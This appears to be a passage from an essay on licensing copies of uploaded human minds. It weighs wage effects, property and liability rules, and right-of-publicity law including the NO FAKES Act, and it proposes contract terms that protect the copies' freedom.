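Hanson claims only that we have no good reason to expect most uploads to be slaves, and he thinks full control would probably be efficient in some jobs if the law allowed it. Even if most uploads were free, the number of slaves could be enormous. If 1% of a trillion uploads were slaves, there would be ten billion slaves, more than the number of people alive today.

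A copy in debt is not necessarily free either. Hanson observes that the harder it is for a worker under mixed control to change jobs, the more she resembles a slave. The same is true of a debtor whose lender can repossess the machine she runs on.

### What copying does to wages

A copy can refuse the developer's terms only if some other employer will pay her enough to live on, so the developer's power also depends on wages. Hanson argued in 1994 that copying would lower wages sharply. An upload who is willing to be copied at a given wage will keep making copies as long as the job pays more. If there are even a few such uploads, but too many to collude, wages should fall to near the lowest that any capable upload will accept.

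Suppose clients employ 10,000 contract lawyers at $100,000 a year and would employ 50,000 at $20,000. None of the existing lawyers would work for less than $60,000, but one newly uploaded lawyer thinks a copy's life is worthwhile at any wage above $20,000. She makes copies, or sells licences to make them, until the wage is close to $20,000. There are now 50,000 contract lawyers, nearly all copies of her, and the original 10,000 have left the work. Clients still pay $1 billion a year in total, but they get five times as many lawyers.

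Wages would take time to fall. Workers learn much of a job from colleagues, and Hanson expects jobs that need a human body, such as a janitor's, to be safe for longer than a programmer's. Wages would stop falling when almost no capable upload thought copies worth making at the going wage, or when a lower standard of living would make workers too unproductive to pay for even that standard. He expects the first limit to weaken, because the people willing to work for the least would make the most copies. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay.

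The lawyer's limit of 1,000 copies doesn't protect her from any of this. Even if she refuses to license at all, another lawyer can sell an unlimited licence and her wage will fall. She may therefore decide to take the $1 million while somebody is still offering it. Each lawyer could reason this way, and all of them could end up selling even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

Lowering other workers' wages harms those workers, but that is separate from wronging the copies. Suppose a developer keeps one captive copy on a hidden machine. Her work has no measurable effect on anybody's pay, but the developer wrongs her as seriously as if there were a million of her. Now suppose a million free copies each own a machine and are glad to have been made. They could ruin the existing lawyers even though nobody had wronged the copies. The lawyers would lose what they would lose if a hundred new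 law schools opened, and nobody owes them a guarantee that clients will keep paying $100,000.

The two complaints also differ in whether money could settle them. Hanson expects copying to increase total wealth, so a government could tax uploads and copies to compensate the people who lost out. He adds that the losers might be hard to identify, and that the tax would take money from people who were poor per copy and give it to the relatively rich. Still, a displaced lawyer with a good enough pension may have no complaint left, while a captive copy would keep hers whatever the developer paid her, because she would still be captive.

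A commenter in the reading group insisted that a low wage is nothing like slavery, which is right as long as the copies can leave. Most people in history were poor without being slaves, and poor uploads could live without hunger, cold or sickness in surroundings we would consider luxurious. But a copy who earns only what it costs to run her can't save for a second machine or survive a month without work, so low wages strengthen the hold of any developer that wants to keep her.

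A developer that pays its captive copies only their upkeep can undercut every firm whose workers can quit, whether those workers are humans or free copies. Those firms must then cut wages, replace their workers or close. Lawyers who lose their jobs as a result have a better complaint than those who lose them to free copies, because the developer could offer such low prices only by holding people against their will.

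## Which limits would allow some licences and forbid others?

A legislature could stop developers from keeping copies captive by banning all copying licences, but that would also ban the free licence, under which the copies may leave as soon as they wake. The law could instead allow some uses of a mind's pattern and forbid others, as it does with the kidneys, historic houses and copyrights that people own.

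### Three ways to protect a right

The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave the best-known account of such limits in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants your right needs your agreement and must pay what you ask. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your agreement if they pay a price set by a court or another official. Under a rule of inalienability, you can't transfer the right even if you want to.

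All three rules can apply to the same house. A neighbour who wants to buy it has to pay the owner's price, the government can take it for a new road and pay its market value, and a sale is void if the owner was too drunk to understand it.

The lawyer's $1 million contract relies on a property rule, since the developer may copy her only on terms she accepts. Under a liability rule, a court might value each copy at $1,000, and any company could then make 1,000 copies of her without asking and send her $1 million. She would receive the same amount as under the contract, but have no say in whether the copies existed or how the company treated them. American law has a liability rule for songs, which lets other musicians record a song for a fixed royalty once it has been released. A bad cover version does its composer little harm, but copying the lawyer creates a new person who remembers her childhood,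 which matters a great deal to both of them.

A liability rule makes more sense when it protects the developer. If the lawyer may cancel the licence by returning $1,000 for every copy the developer hasn't started, the developer can't hold out for more. The law could also make part of the lawyer's right inalienable, so that she could license copies but never sign away her own backups.

In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity*, the law professor Rothman (2012) recounts why Calabresi and Melamed thought some rights should be inalienable. One reason was to protect people from their own bad decisions, including people who would welcome the protection. They also considered harm to others and things that are very hard to value. Harm to others is the best of these reasons for limiting copying licences, because the lawyer's decision affects up to 1,000 people besides herself.

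### Whether the money is the problem

In the 1980s Margaret Radin, another American legal scholar, used the term "market-inalienable" for things that people may give away but not sell. In most countries, for example, a mother may give up her baby for adoption but may not charge for it. Radin feared that selling babies, organs or sex would lead us to see people as interchangeable goods with a price. A licence to make 1,000 identical copies of a lawyer at $1,000 each seems an example of this. A law based on Radin's view might let the lawyer permit copying as a favour but not for a fee.

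Rothman is less worried because we put a price on parts of people's lives all the time without valuing them only for money. Radin herself accepted that in an imperfect world it may be better to allow some of these sales.

In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. They therefore reject limits that apply only when money changes hands. They accept that some things are wrong to hand over even for free, and that people can sell things in wrongful ways, such as by fraud.

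The two licences support their view. If the lawyer gave the developer a command licence as a present, her copies would be just as captive as if she had charged for it. Charging $1 million for a licence that leaves her copies free would not make any of them captive.

Payment can still distort her choice. If the developer offers $1,000 a copy for a free licence and $5,000 for a command licence, she could make an extra $4 million on 1,000 copies by giving up freedom that belongs to them. Selling babies raises the same difficulty, since a mother who needs money may choose the richest family instead of the kindest. Brennan and Jaworski could reply that an agency might screen the families first and let only approved ones bid.

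A similar reply works for copying. If the law forbids command licences, nobody can earn the extra $4 million. The lawyer can then charge only for terms under which her copies are treated acceptably, and it is hard to see why she may grant those terms for free but not for money.

### Selling a face or a voice

No country has rules for selling copies of a mind, but lawyers have argued for decades about selling a likeness. In more than half of American states, people have a right of publicity, which lets them sue anyone who uses their name, face or voice without permission, though the use usually has to be commercial. Most courts and scholars assume that people can sell their right of publicity outright, but Rothman argues that living people shouldn't be able to.

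Her argument depends on distinguishing a person from whoever owns the right to that person's identity. If an actor assigned the right to a company, the company could put his face in advertisements he hated and stop him from endorsing anything himself. It might even end his career, because a studio would need the company's permission to film him.

Creditors could gain the same power. O. J. Simpson lost a $33.5 million civil case over the deaths of Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman, and vowed never to pay. The Goldman family obtained the copyright in his book *If I Did It*. But in 2006 a California judge refused to transfer Simpson's right of publicity to Goldman's estate, comparing such a transfer to involuntary servitude.

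Rothman also argues that nobody can really separate an identity from the person who has it. Tiger Woods, for example, lost many endorsements after scandals about his private life. If someone else had owned his right of publicity, Woods could still have wrecked its value, and the owner could have damaged his career. This argument is even stronger against assigning the right to copy a pattern, because the lawyer still runs on the pattern after she signs.

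Rothman would still allow licences if they are narrow and short. Her example is permission to use a player's name or picture on baseball cards for no more than three years. She would accept some exclusive licences if a person who broke one owed damages but could never be barred from using their own identity. Creditors could take the income from licences, but not the right itself.

Rothman's critics think it unfair that celebrities can own something valuable that their creditors can't take. Rothman agrees that this looks unfair, but concludes that the right should be less transferable for everyone. The lawyer's creditors could likewise take her $1 million but couldn't license her to someone else to raise more. The lawyer's copies need this protection more than she does. Without it, if a copy didn't pay her hardware bill, a lender could take her pattern and make more copies of her.

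Generative AI makes long licences riskier, because a studio can now produce performances that an actor never gave. Mundy-Jackson (2026), in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, reports that contestants on *America's Got Talent* sign away their publicity rights for ever, even for media not yet invented. Mundy-Jackson argues that perpetual licences to make deepfakes raise questions of personhood as well as publicity, and that courts should refuse to enforce them until legislatures give more guidance.

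*Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI model built from someone's personal data to reproduce her knowledge and behaviour should belong to her, not to the company that runs it. This rule is attractive as long as the twin is only an imitation, but if the twin were itself a person, the rule would make one person the owner of another.

### The NO FAKES Act

A bill in Congress would adopt a compromise much like Rothman's. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, S. 4591, would create a federal property right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. While she is alive, these rules would apply:

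- She can't assign the right, but she can license all or part of it, exclusively or not.
- A licence is valid for at most ten years. It must be in writing and describe the intended uses reasonably specifically.
- If she is under 18, a licence is valid for at most five years, ends on her eighteenth birthday in any case, and needs a court's approval.
- These limits on licences don't apply if a union agreement that deals with digital replicas governs the licence.

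After her death, her heirs could sell the right. It would last for ten years, or up to seventy if they kept using it.

The sponsors then revised the bill in committee. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) adds that nobody can take the right from a living person through bankruptcy, debt collection or a court order, the same result Simpson's judge reached. It also requires a living adult to sign her own licence, whereas the first version let a representative sign for her. A similar rule for copying would stop the lawyer from signing away her copies' rights as their representative.

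The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act in June, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, angering its Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 versions failed to pass, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The current bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

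### Where a copy differs from a likeness

All these rules protect the person who grants the licence. None protects the replica, because a digital image of an actor has no interests to protect. The bill also defines an individual as a human being, living or dead, so an AI would have no right even over its own voice. If the scan that created an upload destroyed her brain and a court considered her dead, her heirs might own the right to her voice and face, and she might need their permission to perform in public.

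The difference matters most when a licence ends. Under the bill, a studio may keep using a replica it made under a valid licence, as long as it follows the licence's terms. That makes sense for a film, which shouldn't have to disappear because an actor's contract has run out. If the same rule applied to the lawyer's copies, the developer could keep using them under the old terms for the rest of their lives. A rule that replicas must disappear when the licence ends would be even worse, because the developer would have to delete up to 1,000 people. When a copying licence ends, the developer should have to stop making new copies, and the existing ones should carry on with their lives.

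A time limit also protects copies less than it protects actors. If an actor grants a three-year licence, the studio can't make new replicas of her in the fourth year. But a developer licensed to copy a mind could start all 1,000 copies in the first week.

The bill's treatment of children is a better model. Courts must approve a child's licence because an adult may be signing for someone who will have to live with the result. The licence ends at 18, when the child can decide for herself. The lawyer's copies will also have to live with a deal they didn't sign, but they can decide for themselves as soon as they wake.

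### Protections for the copies

The first protection is that every copy should own herself from the moment she starts to run, and no contract should change that. This answers both the objection from self-enslavement and the claim that people own what they make. The rule should also forbid the developer from editing the file before running it. Otherwise the developer could respect her right to refuse while making sure she would never want to. If she wants to be edited, she can agree once she is running.

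A copy also needs a right to leave and the means to keep running afterwards. Without those means, she can't safely refuse the developer's terms, so her consent means little and the developer still dominates her. One solution is for an independent company, a custodian, to run the copies on its own machines. The developer would send them work over the internet, as it would to a remote employee. The developer could stop paying a copy, but it couldn't pause her, read her private messages or restart her from a file saved before she resigned.

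The custodian would then have much of the power the developer had. Each copy should therefore be able to move to another custodian and keep a backup with a third company. The copy would still depend on somebody's computers, but no single company could end her life or hide what it had done.

Third, each copy should have a veto on further copying. Nobody should copy her as she is now without her consent, except to back her up or move her at her request. Nobody should grant a new licence for the pattern that the original and the copies share unless all of them agree, as under the British copyright rule. This prevents them from undercutting one another.

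Finally, a limit on numbers answers the objection from selection, because a developer could no longer make a million copies of the one mind in 10,000 who asks for no safeguards. The limit has to apply to a whole family of copies. If it applied to each seller separately, the lawyer could license 1,000 copies, those copies could license a million in total, and that million could license a billion.

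Such a limit wouldn't protect wages. In the earlier example, pay for contract lawyers fell from $100,000 to $20,000 when their number rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Forty lawyers with 1,000 copies each could supply all 40,000 extra workers. To keep pay up, a government would have to limit the total number of contract lawyers, as some cities limit taxis, and clients could fairly object to that. The figure of 1,000 is also arbitrary, but that alone is no reason to reject it, since speed limits are arbitrary too.

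### The $1 million deal, redrafted

The lawyer and the developer could make a deal that includes all four protections.

| Term | First version | Redrafted version |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 1,000 copies ever run | The same, including any copies of copies |
| Time | No end date | Three years, and the lawyer can stop new copies at any time with 90 days' notice |
| The file | The developer receives it | A custodian keeps it and starts the copies unedited |
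| Pace | As fast as the developer likes | Ten copies first, and the rest after six months if at least nine of the ten are content |
| Work | Not stated | Each copy can decline the job or quit |
| Leaving | Not stated | The developer pays for a copy's first three months elsewhere |
| Further licences | Not stated | The original and every copy must agree |
| Payment | $1 million to the lawyer when she signs | $1,000 as each copy starts, half for the copy and half for the lawyer |

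The developer would pay for copies only as they start, so the lawyer could cancel without owing a refund. The custodian would give each copy her $500 immediately but hold the lawyer's $500 for a year. The lawyer would then get the money unless that copy had said she would rather not have been made on these terms. The lawyer would receive $450,000 if 90% of the copies approved but only $50,000 if 10% did, so she would have a strong reason to insist on good terms.

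The trial with ten copies is less informative than one with ten strangers would be, because the copies have the same character and memories and will probably agree more often. But they can have different managers and different luck with clients, and they would discover any problem that affects all of them before the developer starts the other 990.

The deal can still be a good one for the developer under these terms. Suppose a copy costs $500 a month to run, and 300 of the 1,000 decline the job. The developer pays $1 million in fees and $450,000 to support the 300 for three months, so it gets 700 trained contract lawyers for about $2,070 each, plus whatever the custodian charges. By comparison, if a recruitment agency charged a fifth of first-year salary, hiring one human lawyer at $100,000 would cost $20,000 in fees. A developer that wants lawyers should find the redrafted deal attractive,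 so one that refuses it probably wants control over them.

### What the limits would cost

These limits would reduce some sellers' income. Mundy-Jackson notes that the basketball player LeBron James signed a lifetime deal with Nike worth about $1 billion, roughly twice what he has earned from playing. A three-year limit on licences would have ruled out that deal. The lawyer would also earn less under the redrafted deal, at most $500,000 instead of $1 million. Rothman accepts that identity-holders may lose some income under her proposal, and compares that income to the money people could make by selling themselves into slavery.

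Limits on transfer don't seem to destroy markets, and they can benefit sellers as a group by preventing buyers from demanding every right. American copyright law lets many authors take back rights they have sold, starting 35 years after the sale. Mundy-Jackson observes that the market for copyrighted works still thrives, and that artists like Paul McCartney have used this power to get better deals. American college athletes couldn't profit from their own names and likenesses until their association gave up its control. A market then appeared, which one estimate valued at up to $1 billion by 2023.

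Another drawback is that some people would never exist. If safeguards led the developer to order 600 copies instead of 1,000, there would be 400 fewer people who might have enjoyed their lives. Nobody would be wronged, but someone who wants as much happiness in the world as possible would count it as a loss. The loss may be smaller than it appears, because someone else could rent the developer's unused computers to run free copies. The total number of digital minds probably depends more on how much hardware there is than on whether developers may hold minds captive.

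Evasion is a more serious objection. A file can cross a border in seconds, and a country with strict rules may lose business to one with none, where the copies would be worse off. Hidden captives would also be hard to find. If a captive earns her developer $50,000 a year after costs, and inspectors find 5% of hidden copies each year, the fine must exceed $1 million a copy to make keeping her unprofitable. Keeping the file with a custodian would help, since a developer that never has the file can't smuggle it abroad, but thieves could still steal it.

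A complete ban on copying would be even harder to enforce, because every company that wanted copies would have to buy them illegally, including those that would have accepted the redrafted terms. If licences on those terms are legal, smugglers lose these companies as customers, and inspectors can concentrate on developers that want captive copies.

Hanson preferred taxing copies to forbidding them, and he has a good case when the harm is falling wages. Suppose a government taxes each of the contract lawyers in the earlier example $4,000 a year. The copies already earn the least they will accept, $20,000, so clients must pay $24,000. If clients still spend $1 billion in total, they hire about 41,700 lawyers instead of 50,000. The tax raises about $167 million, enough to give each of the 10,000 displaced lawyers nearly $16,700 a year. The copies take home as much as before the tax, and clients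 still get four times as many lawyers as before copying.

A tax could also replace the limit on family size, if the rate rose steeply with each new copy. The lawyer might pay little for her hundredth copy and a great deal for her ten-thousandth. But a developer that wanted a million docile voters might still be willing to pay the tax.

Taxing captivity would be a mistake, because it would amount to a liability rule for the copies' freedom. A developer could hold a copy against her will as long as it paid the price the government set, and the more profitable her work was, the more easily the developer could afford to keep her.
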